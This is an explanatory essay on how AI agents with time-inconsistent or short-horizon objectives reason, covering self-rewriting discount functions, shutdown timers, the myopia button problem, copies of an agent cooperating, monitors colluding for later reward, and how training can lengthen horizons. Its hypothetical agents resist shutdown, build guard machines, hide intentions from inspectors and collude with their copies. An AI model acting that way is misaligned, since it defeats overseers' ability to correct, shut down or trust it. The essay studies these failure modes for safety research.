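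At time 0, the agent would therefore pay up to 0.09 to make sure that it waits. A trader could also exploit the agent. Suppose the agent starts with a right to the 10, and at time 0 the trader charges 0.05 to exchange this for a right to the 12. At time 9, the 10 is worth 5 and the 12 is worth 4, so the agent pays another 0.50 to change back. It then holds the same right it started with and has lost 0.55.

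Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe the rewrite that would solve the problem for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities or better. The AGI originally gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). It changes this weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. The rewritten AGI gives each date the same weight that the original gave it on the day of the rewrite.

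This successor grows more patient over time. On its first day, a one-day delay halves the value of a reward due immediately. After nine days, the same delay removes only an eleventh of the value, and after 99 days, less than a hundredth. An AI would gradually lose the impatience its designers relied on, without ever acting against the preferences it had when it rewrote itself.

The effect is starker for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which reduces all later rewards by an extra factor on top of ordinary geometric discounting. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the economist David Laibson introduced it as a more tractable approximation. The courier that kept putting off its repair had weights of this type, with 1 for today and ½ for every later day. If it freezes those weights today, its successor will care equally about every day from tomorrow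 onwards.

Hyperbolic discounting would be a poor safeguard even if the agent didn't remove it, because it reduces distant rewards far less than exponential discounting does. In the takeover estimate, which uses exponential discounting, a delay of 100 half-lives divides the prize by about 10^30. Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + delay) also halve a reward after one period, but they divide it by only 101 after 100 periods.

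Miller and Yampolskiy compare these rewrites to changes an AI might make to its goals to influence other agents, because an agent with shifting preferences has to treat its future selves as partly other agents. But the rewrites also fit the usual argument for goal preservation. If the agent does nothing, its ranking of the same two rewards will change as time passes, and freezing the weights prevents that.

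### When a hyperbolic curve is a belief

An agent may have hyperbolic weights and still have no reason to rewrite itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) consider an agent that discounts because a reward might become unavailable before it arrives. The risk is the same in every period, but the agent doesn't know how high it is. Averaging over the possible risks gives a hyperbolic discount curve, which is exactly 1/(1 + t) for one set of beliefs about the risk.

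As time passes and the reward remains available, the agent learns that the risk is probably low. If it has kept a reward until time 10, its chance of keeping it until time 11 is (1/12) ÷ (1/11) = 11/12. At time 10, the reward of 12 is therefore worth 12 × 11/12 = 11, compared with 10 for the reward it could take immediately. The agent still waits, as it planned to at time 0.

These are the same relative weights that Miller and Yampolskiy's agent gets by rewriting itself. An agent that is impatient because it fears losing the reward gets them from ordinary learning. An observer who saw only an agent's choices at time 0 could not tell which kind it was, so hyperbolic-looking choices at a single moment are weak evidence that a system will want to modify itself.

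### What the rewrite is worth

An agent that can't rewrite itself may still be able to plan around its future choices. Suppose the courier can take a job that pays 4 today, or a longer job that pays 1 today. If it takes the longer job, it can choose tomorrow to receive either 3 that day and nothing afterwards, or 1 that day and 3 the day after. Today, the courier gives the three days weights of 2, 1 and 2. Tomorrow, it will give the last two days weights of 3 and 1.

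By today's weights, the short job is worth 2 × 4 = 8. The longer job is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 if tomorrow's courier waits for the final payment, but only 2 + 3 = 5 if it takes the 3. Tomorrow's courier will take the 3, because by its weights this is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6. The example comes from Lattimore and Hutter, and the result depends on how much the courier knows and can do:

- If it doesn't foresee the change, it takes the longer job and gets 5.
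- If it foresees the change but can't prevent it, it takes the short job and gets 8.
- If it can rewrite itself, it takes the longer job, makes sure that it will wait, and gets 9.

The rewrite is worth 1 to a courier that foresees the change. A courier that doesn't foresee it would gain 4, but sees no need for a rewrite until it has been through such a reversal. An agent can therefore have a reason to rewrite its discounting after a loss, because it has learned that its future choices won't match its present plans.

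Planning around future choices is a game between the agent's successive selves. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a policy such that no self would gain by deviating for one step if all later selves followed it. There may be several equilibria. In the rising-fee example, the courier with a two-day window could collect on the first even-numbered day or the first odd-numbered day, depending on what it expects its later selves to do.

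Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) prove that one exists for a broad class of problems if the agent may choose at random. They then study a method that repeatedly adjusts the agent's policy to the future that policy would produce. When the problem includes a bonus for randomness, the method converges if discounting is strong enough. In an example with two situations and weak discounting, it can alternate between two policies forever, even though there is only one equilibrium. An agent that freezes its weights avoids this problem because it no longer has to predict future selves that disagree with it.

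An experiment with game-playing programs gives some idea of how much inconsistency hurts performance. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) trained a program whose weights were fixed at the start of each game but whose policy could change during play. They compared it with an earlier method that applied the hyperbolic weights afresh at every step. The program with fixed weights did better in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a mean improvement of about 40% and a median of 18%. It still did considerably better than an inconsistent program that was also given the time.

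The training was short, with three runs per game, and no program chose its own discounting. But the developers had in effect made the change that Miller and Yampolskiy expect an AI to make to itself. Moghimi and colleagues describe a way to keep such an agent from becoming ever more patient. The agent follows the hyperbolic weights until a day's delay reduces a reward's value by only a chosen proportion, then discounts geometrically at that rate.

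Small inconsistencies give an agent little reason to change. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from shifting preferences, measured by the agent's initial weights, is at most the sum of the step-to-step changes in the weights, plus a small allowance for the distant future. Rounding errors in a geometric discount function therefore do little harm, and fixing them would not justify a rewrite that used many resources.

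### Why an AI might leave the inconsistency alone

Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, it will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most mathematically possible ways of discounting are. But this doesn't show that training picks among them at random. Developers of reinforcement-learning systems usually choose geometric discounting, which is time-consistent. The argument is stronger for a system that copies human preferences, because many human preferences are already time-inconsistent.

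Even an inconsistent AI might not rewrite itself at once. Its designers may have blocked changes to its utility function, or it may dislike such changes for their own sake. An AI that planned to turn on its developers might keep the inconsistency for a time to hide its ability to alter its goals. An AI racing to claim distant resources might lose too much by pausing even briefly, which is the rewrite condition with a high cost C.

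The AI could also bind its future self without changing its objective. A person who doubts that they will clean their room tomorrow can promise to pay a roommate $1,000 if they don't. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI might reduce its future self's intelligence, resources or information. The future self would know what its predecessor wanted and that its predecessor had been better placed to decide, so it might follow the old plan as the safest course. This would be dangerous if the future self met a situation that the plan did not cover. Blocking changes to the utility function may therefore lead a time-inconsistent AI to damage its own abilities instead. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing a time-consistent objective from the start.

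### Fixed deadlines and the shutdown timer

A fixed deadline meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition in the simplest way. The agent gives weight 1 to every step before the deadline and 0 to every step after it, and these weights don't change as the deadline approaches. Suppose a courier cares about deliveries up to Sunday and someone offers to move its deadline to the following Sunday. The courier has no reason to accept, because its present weights give the extra deliveries no value. It may also have a reason to refuse, because its successor might save fuel this week to use next week, which the courier would count as a loss.

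But once Sunday has passed, this courier is indifferent to everything, including whether it keeps running. Designers can make it stop by adding a shutdown timer, which is a penalty for still being active after the deadline.

Suppose the courier can earn between 0 and 10 a day for seven days, so its total is at most 70. The designers set the penalty at 100 times this maximum, or 7,000. If q is the probability that the courier's policy leaves it running after the deadline, the policy is worth at most 70 − 7,000q. A policy that is certain to shut the courier down in time is worth at least 0, because the earnings can't be negative. If such a policy exists, the best policy is also worth at least 0, so its q must satisfy 70 − 7,000q ≥ 0, which means q is at most 1%. With a penalty of K times the maximum, the best policy's chance of failing to shut the courier down is at most 1/K.

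The courier has a reason to keep its clock accurate rather than set it back a day to avoid shutting down. It would decide before the deadline, using the objective it has then. It would foresee that setting the clock back would leave it running after the true deadline, when the extra day's earnings would not count and it would incur the penalty of 7,000. For the same reason, it would not delete the penalty.

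This argument holds only if the objective refers to the actual time. If the penalty depends on what the clock shows, the courier can avoid it by setting the clock back, and so has a reason to. Miller and Yampolskiy raise the more exotic problem that an agent whose weights depend on its own elapsed time might travel to change those weights, since clocks that move fast or sit near a black hole run slow relative to others.

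A shutdown timer is easier to design than a shutdown button because it runs out whatever the agent does. An agent with a button may have a reason to stop people from pressing it, or to make them press it, depending on which outcome it values more. But because the timer is fixed, it gives people no way to correct the agent before the deadline, and the agent may resist being switched off before then.

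How far an agent would go to avoid being shut down depends on how much time it has. A robot with ten minutes to fold laundry has no reason to start a takeover that needs a day. But it should spend two minutes protecting itself from interference, a fifth of its folding time, if it thinks the chance of someone otherwise switching it off at the start is above 20%. An agent with no deadline could care a great deal about even a tiny chance of shutdown, because it would have much more to lose.

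Even if the agent keeps its time limit, its actions could have long-term effects. It might build a successor that has no limit, trade with agents that care about the distant future, or take precautions in case its clock is wrong.

### Agents that care only about the current step

An agent that cares only about the current step has no reason to rewrite itself. When the discount factor γ is 0, the realistic measure of Everitt and colleagues, E[u + γV(π′)], becomes E[u]. The successor's policy π′ drops out, so the agent is indifferent to whether its successor would be patient or impatient. If the rewrite would reduce its current utility at all, the agent won't make it.

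This agent is technically not time-consistent, because today it gives tomorrow's rewards a weight of 0, tomorrow it will give them a weight of 1, and no multiple of 0 is 1. But today it has no preference about what it does tomorrow, so tomorrow's choice can't go against its present wishes. The agent with the two-step window did have a preference about what it would do tomorrow, and that was its reason to bind itself.

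For the same reason, the agent won't resist being rewritten. If its developers plan to replace its objective overnight, locking them out would take some effort and bring no benefit today. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on short-sighted AI, adds that deceiving developers can mean giving up reward now for reward later, which such an agent should be unwilling to do. The post also warns that there are several ways short-sightedness can fail to prevent deception.

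Indifference makes the agent as easy to corrupt as it is to correct. Anyone who offered the courier 0.01 today could get it to install a successor with any objective, including one with no time limit. The courier would make the same change without being offered anything if the new program made today's delivery slightly faster. Like the ignorant agent, it might also rewrite itself by accident.

The forum post *Partial Agency* points to a related weakness, which is that patient agents can exploit impatient ones. The post questions its author's long-held assumption that agents tend to get rid of such limits in the long run, since short-sighted agents are so common. Being exploitable in this way doesn't always give an agent a reason to change. A courier with γ = 0.5 would sell a payment of 10 due in ten days for 0.01, because it values that payment at 10 × 0.5^10, which is slightly less. The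 buyer gains a lot, but the courier also profits by its own weights, so it has no reason to become more patient.

Many systems learn in episodes, stretches of activity over which developers add up the reward before adjusting the system. An agent that cares only about the current episode has a fixed deadline, the end of that episode. It has reason to resist a change that would lower its reward before then, but it is indifferent to a change that takes effect afterwards. Developers who want to replace its objective without resistance should therefore wait until the episode is over, and do nothing beforehand that reduces the reward it can still earn.

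## Could a time-limited agent serve long-term ends without changing its objective?

An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to lengthen its time limit. It may still do things that mainly benefit later episodes, because its current reward can depend on what other agents choose, including earlier versions of itself.

### The button problem

*Open Problems with Myopia* tests short-sighted agents with a button. Pressing it gives the agent +1 in the current episode and gives the agent in the next episode −10. Designers who want a short-sighted agent want it to press every time, because an agent that gives up reward now to benefit a later episode could also behave well only while its developers are watching.

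A short-sighted agent seems certain to press, since pressing adds 1 to its reward whatever the previous agent did. But suppose the same program runs in every episode, and each agent knows this. Each can then expect its predecessor to have chosen as it does now. If they all press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. An agent that reasons this way refrains in order to do better in its own episode, and its objective still gives no weight to the next one. (The post has "press" in one sentence where the argument requires "refrain".)

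The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld describes it as a reason to cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Here the opponent is the same program one episode earlier, and even a slight similarity can be enough. Suppose the predecessor pressed with probability a if this agent presses, and b if it refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10a and refraining is worth −10b, so refraining is better whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.1.

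A CDT agent presses anyway, because it can't affect what its predecessor did. An EDT agent refrains only until it learns whether its predecessor pressed, just as it wouldn't pay Parfit's driver once it was in town. Cooperation can also fail if the agents know their positions. The first agent has no predecessor, so it presses. The second can work this out and presses too, and so on.

A similar problem could arise with a trading program that its owner restarts every morning and scores only on that day's return. Today's copy would earn more if yesterday's had set up a profitable trade for it. A copy that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would take the profit and prepare nothing for tomorrow. But copies that expected one another to make the same choice would each prepare the next day's trades, and together they would behave like a long-term investor.

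*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the argument to an AI that cares, at each action, only about the reward for that action. Such an AI might seize control of the reward system over a series of actions, but it would then have to reward the earlier actions that had made this possible. A strict CDT agent wouldn't do this. But an AI in full control of the rewards would give up almost nothing by doing it, so even a slight regard for its earlier actions would be enough. The AI might also be tempted at each action to leave the risky work to its other actions. Redwood Research still considers such collusion quite plausible.

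### Not knowing which step it is

Now suppose that pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000 instead of from the next agent. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. For an agent that doesn't know its step and gives probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so it refrains if p is above 10%. For example, suppose it knows only the length of the run and considers every step equally likely. It presses in a run of 1,111 steps, where p is 111/1,111, or just under 10%, but refrains in a run of 1,112 steps, where p is just over 10%.

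This case requires no superrationality. Even a CDT agent refrains, because its own press might cost it 10 in the current step.

A variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows the same effect. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Before scoring, there is a 50% chance that the players' moves are swapped, so when only one defects, each player expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0.5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0.5 and defecting yields −1. Selfish players therefore cooperate. Any swap probability s above one third is enough, because defecting against a cooperator then yields 2 − 3s, which is less than 1.

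*Open Problems with Myopia* compares an agent that doesn't know its place in time to people behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. Such an agent may likewise look after all the places in time it could occupy. If it can't tell whether it is in training or in use, it might behave deceptively because the expected benefit in one case outweighs the loss in the other.

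The post also describes an agent with two buttons. "STOP" ends the run and gives the agent a reward of 1. "DEFERENCE" gives the previous episode's agent 10 and takes 1 from the current agent. An agent that is sure it exists should press STOP. But the agent can't rule out that it is a simulation its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist, so it may press DEFERENCE to improve its chance of existing. The predecessor might not need a simulation if it could work out its successor's choice by reasoning. The worry is that a deployed system would keep serving the aims of its earlier versions for the same reason.

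### Successors without a limit

A time limit also leaves gaps that don't depend on reasoning about copies. Suppose the courier cares about deliveries only until Sunday and wants a machine to sort this week's parcels. It doesn't care what the machine does on Monday. If a sorting program with no time limit is slightly quicker to write, the courier will write that one.

One reply is that the courier has no reason to seek out an unlimited successor, and that a copy with the same objective would also stop pursuing it on Sunday. Designers could add a tie-breaker that makes the courier choose the plan that uses the least energy when several score equally well. But the tie-breaker would have to count the energy that the sorting machine uses after Sunday, which gives the courier a preference about the period its designers wanted it to ignore. The tie-breaker also has no effect if the unlimited machine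 is even slightly better this week. A shutdown timer has a similar gap unless its penalty covers every machine the courier builds.

### Payment now for help later

A time-limited agent has more reason to build a successor with no time limit if others will help it in return. A robot with ten minutes to fold laundry might build an AI that will spend years gathering resources, and promise those resources to anyone who helps with the folding now. The robot gives up nothing it values. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that such AIs can often be satisfied with so few resources that other AIs, or people trying to take power, could easily manipulate them. The incentives might even come from outside the AI project.

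The buyers don't need long horizons either. Suppose a workshop takes three days to build, with each day's work costing 1, and pays 10 on the fourth day. Three robots each care about only two days:

| Robot | Days it cares about | What it does | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | Works on day 1, sells for 2 on day 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 and 3 | Buys for 2 and works on day 2, sells for 4 on day 3 | 1 |
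| C | 3 and 4 | Buys for 4 and works on day 3, collects 10 on day 4 | 5 |

Together they complete a four-day project that none of them would have started alone.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes using a chain of short-term predictions to get long-range forecasts from an AI that cares only about scoring well soon. Suppose developers want to know in January what a price will be in December. They ask the AI to predict its own February forecast, and do the same each month. They score each forecast against the next one, and the November forecast against the actual December price. If each forecast is the AI's best estimate of the next one, the January forecast is also its best estimate of the December price. But the method would fail if the AI cooperated with itself across months. It could give the same arbitrary number every time, and every forecast except the last would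 get a perfect score.

Another option is to leave the long-term judgement to people. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method in which the AI optimises one step at a time for the approval of an overseer who looks further ahead.

Defenders of time limits concede that a limit doesn't remove incentives that come from trade. They claim only that it avoids the extra reasons to seek power that an unlimited horizon creates. How much protection this gives depends on whether anyone with long-term aims can reach the AI, offer it something it wants and trust it to deliver.

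Developers could also make outside offers less tempting. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares an AI that wants reward to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog more responsive to its trainer's treats, but less helpful if it finds food elsewhere or the trainer can't see what it is doing. An AI that already has all the reward it wants would gain little from a bribe. This works only if there is a limit to how much reward the AI wants and developers can provide that much.

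A reward might also come much later. An AI that monitors others could let an attack through because it expects a victorious AI to reward it afterwards. Redwood Research suggests developers might delete the records of the monitor's work so that nobody could later train on that run and reward it. A future AI might still find other ways to reward the monitor, though these would require more computing power.

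### Doubts about the clock and the off switch

Suppose the courier's clock shows Monday, but the courier thinks there is a 1% chance that it is still Sunday. A delivery worth 10 on Sunday then has an expected value of 0.1, so the courier keeps working. It may continue for as long as it has any doubt about the day.

A shutdown timer reverses this. With the penalty of 7,000 for running past the deadline, the courier will stop early rather than attempt one last delivery worth 10 if the chance of being late is above 1 in 700. But it now has a reason to worry about whether it has really shut down, so it might leave behind a guard machine with enough control over its surroundings to make sure.

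The usual reply assumes that the courier can choose a policy that is certain to shut it down, and can do so without giving up anything else it wants. In that case, the courier has no use for a guard. Critics object that a careful reasoner should never be completely certain that a machine will work.

A weaker reply allows for some doubt. If shutdown fails once in a million times, the expected penalty is 7,000/1,000,000 = 0.007. The courier won't build a guard if that means losing 0.01 in deliveries. If the designers had set the penalty at 7,000,000, the expected penalty would be 7 and the guard would be worth building. A higher penalty makes the courier try harder to shut down in time, but it also makes extreme precautions more attractive.

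Even the lower penalty may not be low enough to stop the courier from building a guard. If it finishes its deliveries by noon on Sunday, it can spend the afternoon building one without losing anything, so a gain of 0.007 is reason enough. Designers could have the courier settle for a good enough result and then use as little energy as possible. But they would have to specify what is good enough, and their proof that the timer is reliable would no longer apply, because it covered only an optimising agent.

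### A deliberately limited decision theory

Since much of the trouble comes from agents reasoning too cleverly about other agents and times, *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent that uses it would meet five requirements:

1. It always defects against copies of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and always takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
2. It always tries to cheat on acausal deals, in which agents cooperate by predicting one another without any contact. It may pretend to accept, but it can't commit itself to keeping its side.
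3. It never reasons about which of several possible agents or moments it might be.
4. It never accepts a counterfactual mugging, in which an agent gives something up for the sake of a situation that it knows has not come about.
5. It never turns itself into an agent that breaks these requirements, and never creates one.

CDT meets the requirements on copies, deals and muggings. It might meet the one on position, but only if something also restricts the agent's beliefs, as the 1,112-step version of the button problem shows. One commenter on the post points out that the agent would have to believe that people created it and that no other intelligence had arranged the world those people live in. Being sure who it is wouldn't be enough, because it could be sure that it is in a simulation. The commenter doubts that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

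The agent might instead plan using only its most probable hypothesis. If its only hypotheses were "before step 1,000" and "after step 1,000", it would ignore a 10% chance that it was past step 1,000. But this wouldn't help if it thought it was probably past step 1,000, or probably in a simulation.

### Why the ban on rewriting is hardest to meet

An agent can meet the other four requirements in every choice it makes and still have a reason to abandon them. A CDT agent has such a reason if others will read its code, which is why the agent in Newcomb's problem rewrote itself at 7 a.m., before playing.

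An agent that cares only about the current step has no such motive, but a limit of one day leaves enough time for the agent to benefit from a rewrite. Suppose a stranger offers the courier 5 this evening in return for its services from tomorrow. The stranger can read its program and sees that tomorrow's courier will break the deal, so he won't pay. But this morning the courier can install a program that will serve the stranger from tomorrow. It then gains 5 today and gives no weight to what it loses afterwards. Its inability to commit therefore protects its designers only if it also can't rewrite itself.

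The post says more broadly that CDT agents will modify themselves to accept acausal deals and counterfactual muggings. This isn't true of the original button problem, where the predecessor has already pressed or refrained. A CDT agent that cares only about its own episode therefore gains nothing by installing a program that refrains.

Another commenter applied the five requirements to AIs that seek reward under current training methods. The commenter expected suitable training to favour defection, but thought the ban on self-modification would be hard to guarantee because long-term values seem likely to prevail when an AI reasons at length. Redwood Research similarly argues that an AI has little reason to pass on a goal such as maximising its current reward, whereas even a weak long-term goal gives it a reason to preserve that goal.

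### An agent that thinks it influences nobody

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a version of CDT that removes the motive for rewriting. The L stands for "lonely". Before choosing, the agent removes from its causal model every direct link from its action to other agents' decisions and to its own later ones. It then treats the probabilities of those decisions as fixed, whatever it does. Rewriting itself appears to have no effect, so it has no reason to do so. The courier in the earlier example would assume that the stranger's decision to pay didn't depend on its program, and would leave the program alone.

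The same assumption can make an agent reveal bad intentions. Suppose it passes one checkpoint with an inspector and then one without, but can't tell them apart. Misbehaving at the first earns it 1 and ends the run. Misbehaving only at the second earns it 4, and behaving at both earns it nothing. An agent that misbehaves with probability d at each checkpoint expects d + 4d(1 − d), which is highest when d is 5/8. (The post gives one third, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) An ordinary planner would hide its intentions from the inspector three times in eight. A lonely agent assumes that it can't affect the inspector's decision, so it sees no benefit in behaving at the first checkpoint. It always misbehaves, and the developers find out before they release it.

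However, such an agent can't even ask someone to open a door, because it expects the request to have no effect. If a person decides its reward, every action looks equally good to it. The post therefore recommends using it mainly to imitate people, scoring it on how well its answers match theirs.

The method also depends on the agent correctly identifying other agents. One commenter imagines the agent concluding that it could never influence its future self, but could get what it wants by changing a few logic gates in a processor. Another suggests that a hostile AI could simulate 1,000 copies of the agent and have a simple check, which doesn't count as an agent, reward them for a particular action. If the agent considered itself equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it would almost certainly do what the hostile AI wanted.

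Ignoring its influence on other agents and on its future self can also make the agent reckless. It might burn someone's kite while expecting that person to fly it, or delete itself to free up disk space because it assumes its future self will act the same either way. A defender of the proposal accepts this behaviour because it would also appear in testing, where developers could correct it. A harder problem is that the agent might accidentally create other agents while working on something else. It doesn't want to create them, but because it is indifferent to influencing agents, it also has little reason to avoid creating them.

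## Can training or memory lengthen a short horizon?

In the button problem, an agent might give up reward to benefit a later episode because it reasons about copies of itself. Training or memory can also lead a system to benefit later episodes without this reasoning.

Developers set the length of a training episode, but they can only influence the system's horizon, which is the period whose outcomes affect its choices. A courier rewarded at the end of each day might want to earn as much as possible that day or over a lifetime. Most days both goals lead to the same deliveries, so the reward doesn't show which goal the courier has.

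Daily training favours the shorter-horizon goal when the two goals conflict. Suppose the courier can tidy the depot each evening, which lowers that day's earnings by 1 and raises the next day's by 5. Training that credits each action only with the same day's reward will teach the courier to stop tidying.

Suppose the developers run twenty couriers, each with its own depot, and once a month replace the lowest earners' programs with copies of the highest earners'. A courier that tidies every evening earns 4 more a day than one that never does, so its program spreads. The daily reward hasn't changed, and no courier has reasoned about tomorrow. The monthly copying is a second training process with a longer episode, though the developers may not think of it as training.

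### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this effect. Their learner played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which its opponent's move was its own move from the previous round. It couldn't observe that move, and its rewards were as follows:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
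|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases a learner's reward in the current round by 0.5, but a learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The researchers wanted a learner that ignored later rounds and defected, so they set the discount factor to zero. A learner that cooperated more often than it defected failed the test.

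Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies their learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed.

The outer loop scored each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. By then, a learner that had cooperated throughout was getting 0 and one that had defected throughout was getting −0.5. The outer loop therefore copied the cooperator, even though each learner's own training still pushed it towards defecting.

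Cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues give the example of five cooperators, one of which switches to defecting. It gets 0.5 while the others get 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of them. On the next step, the new defector gets 0.5 and the original gets −0.5, so the outer loop replaces the original with a copy of the new one. One step later, both defectors get −0.5 and the three cooperators get 0, so the outer loop starts to remove the defectors.

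An outer loop can therefore favour cooperation by scoring learners over a longer period or by responding to the correlation between a learner's current action and its previous one. To separate these two effects, the researchers used a different outer loop, which adjusted learners to increase their total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

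A test of correlation alone used Q-learning, which needs no outer loop. If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be defecting or cooperating, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner mostly repeats its previous move, so a long run of defecting pulls the estimate for defecting towards −0.5, and a long run of cooperating pulls the estimate for cooperating towards 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner went on cooperating most of the time, with both estimates at about −0.07. It still did so in runs of 50,000 steps.

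This result depended on how the runs began. The researchers set the starting state to "cooperated" and gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and getting −0.5. Without this start, Q-learning always ended up defecting. Still, the learner reached the behaviour that an evidential decision theorist might have chosen by reasoning, even though it had no long-term aim and no model of its past self.

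### From a toy game to a news feed

In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removed the randomness from the other on the next step, so a learner could accept a larger error now to make its next task easier. Learners under population-based training often did this, but ordinary learners didn't.

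The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in that type, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. A recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning what its readers wanted or by ending up with readers who were easier to predict. Over 20 trials, recommenders under population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed their readers' interests faster and by a larger amount.

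Better recommendations could explain part of this. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training was associated with more change in readers when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The simulated readers were designed to change under any recommender, so the simulation shows that an outer loop can speed up the change, but not how often this happens on real services.

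Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. In the depot example, the developers would send each courier to a new depot every morning, so that its tidying helped another courier. Swapping reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to nearly the ordinary level, although populations of ten with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time. In the news simulation, swapping had no clear effect on how much readers changed, perhaps because the copies of the service soon had different readers and needed different recommendations.

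### Other ways a horizon could grow in training

The forum post *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways that a system trained on short episodes might acquire a longer horizon. Its example is a program that collects stamps and receives a reward each evening for that day's stamps. One way is through an outer loop, a process that tries many settings and keeps whatever works best. The post adds that engineers who do this themselves are running an informal outer loop, though it may select too weakly to matter.

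Another route is trade, either with outsiders or with the program's own copies. Trade with copies is the button problem again, and the post points out that training works against such trade. If cooperating with tomorrow's program means collecting fewer stamps today, each evening's adjustment makes cooperation less likely. The program could still cooperate after training has ended.

The remaining routes need neither an outer loop nor a trading partner:

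- **A simpler goal.** "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight", and training may favour simple goals.
- **Imitation.** A language model asked how a particular entrepreneur would run a company may take on that person's long-term aims for as long as it plays the part.
- **Ratings that look ahead.** Suppose a programmer rates each new feature that an AI writes by guessing how many users it will eventually bring. The AI may learn to make the same forecast and choose features by it, so that it plans for user growth long after the episode. The post takes this argument from Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training*.
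- **Protecting a wrong goal.** Suppose training has produced a program that wants only blue stamps and passes up the others. If it came to care about blue stamps in the future, it might collect every colour during training to avoid being changed. This would raise its reward, so training could lengthen its horizon instead of correcting its goal. The post takes this argument from Evan Hubinger.

The argument from ratings requires the least from the system, since people already rate work by its likely effects. But the AI may care only about the programmer's forecast of those effects. Developers could test this by letting it choose between a feature that the programmer overrates and one that would bring more users. An AI that wanted a high rating would write the overrated one.

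The argument from simplicity is harder to assess, because a goal that is short in English may not be simple for a neural network to represent. One commenter on the post doubted that the program would have a goal of this kind, and expected it to have habits that had led to stamps in the past. Another replied that a program able to plan would outperform one that relied on habit, so selection would favour planning.

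A commenter ranked the simpler goal as the most likely route, then the outer loop and forward-looking ratings, and trade last. The post's author found this order reasonable but noted that many people expect short horizons by default, since training doesn't reward concern for later episodes. The author also believed that nobody had produced a longer horizon without an outer loop, until another commenter pointed to the Q-learning result.

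### Language models look ahead within a document

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. This pretraining looks like an extremely short-sighted task. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three things that people might mean by this and reaches a different answer for each:

| Sense of "myopic" | Does it describe pretraining? |
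|---|---|
| The model doesn't think about the future | No |
| Training values only the accuracy of the next prediction | No |
| Training ignores the effects of a prediction on what comes later | Yes, if the text already exists |

Training a model to predict the next step can reward it for looking further ahead. For example, a model predicts the next move in the record of a chess game better if it works out how the opponent will reply.

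The second depends on the fact that the calculations a model makes at one token remain available when it predicts later ones. Training therefore adjusts those calculations to improve the later predictions too. If preparing for a hard word twenty tokens ahead raises the error on the current token by 0.01 but lowers the error on the later one by 0.05, training will favour the preparation. For example, when a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it begins to retrieve facts about the tower, such as its location, before it needs them. Several commenters added that a model should give up accuracy on the current token only if it lacks the capacity both to predict that token well and to prepare for later ones.

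In informal experiments at the company Conjecture, researchers stopped training from adjusting earlier calculations to help later predictions. They compared four restricted models with four ordinary ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The restriction did little harm to the smallest model, but the harm increased with model size. The researchers gave no figures in their post and warned readers not to treat the experiments as strong evidence.

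Both of these kinds of foresight operate within a single document, so neither amounts to caring about a later episode. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that the equivalent of a longer horizon would be using predictions in one document to do better on another. For example, if developers chose each document based on the model's recent performance, the model might do badly at first so that they would give it easier ones.

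Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for making later text easier to predict, because people have already written the text. Predicting a dull word doesn't make the rest of the sentence more predictable, since the next word in the training text stays the same. Krueger and colleagues designed their prediction test without this fixed sequence, so a wrong answer made the next number easier to predict.

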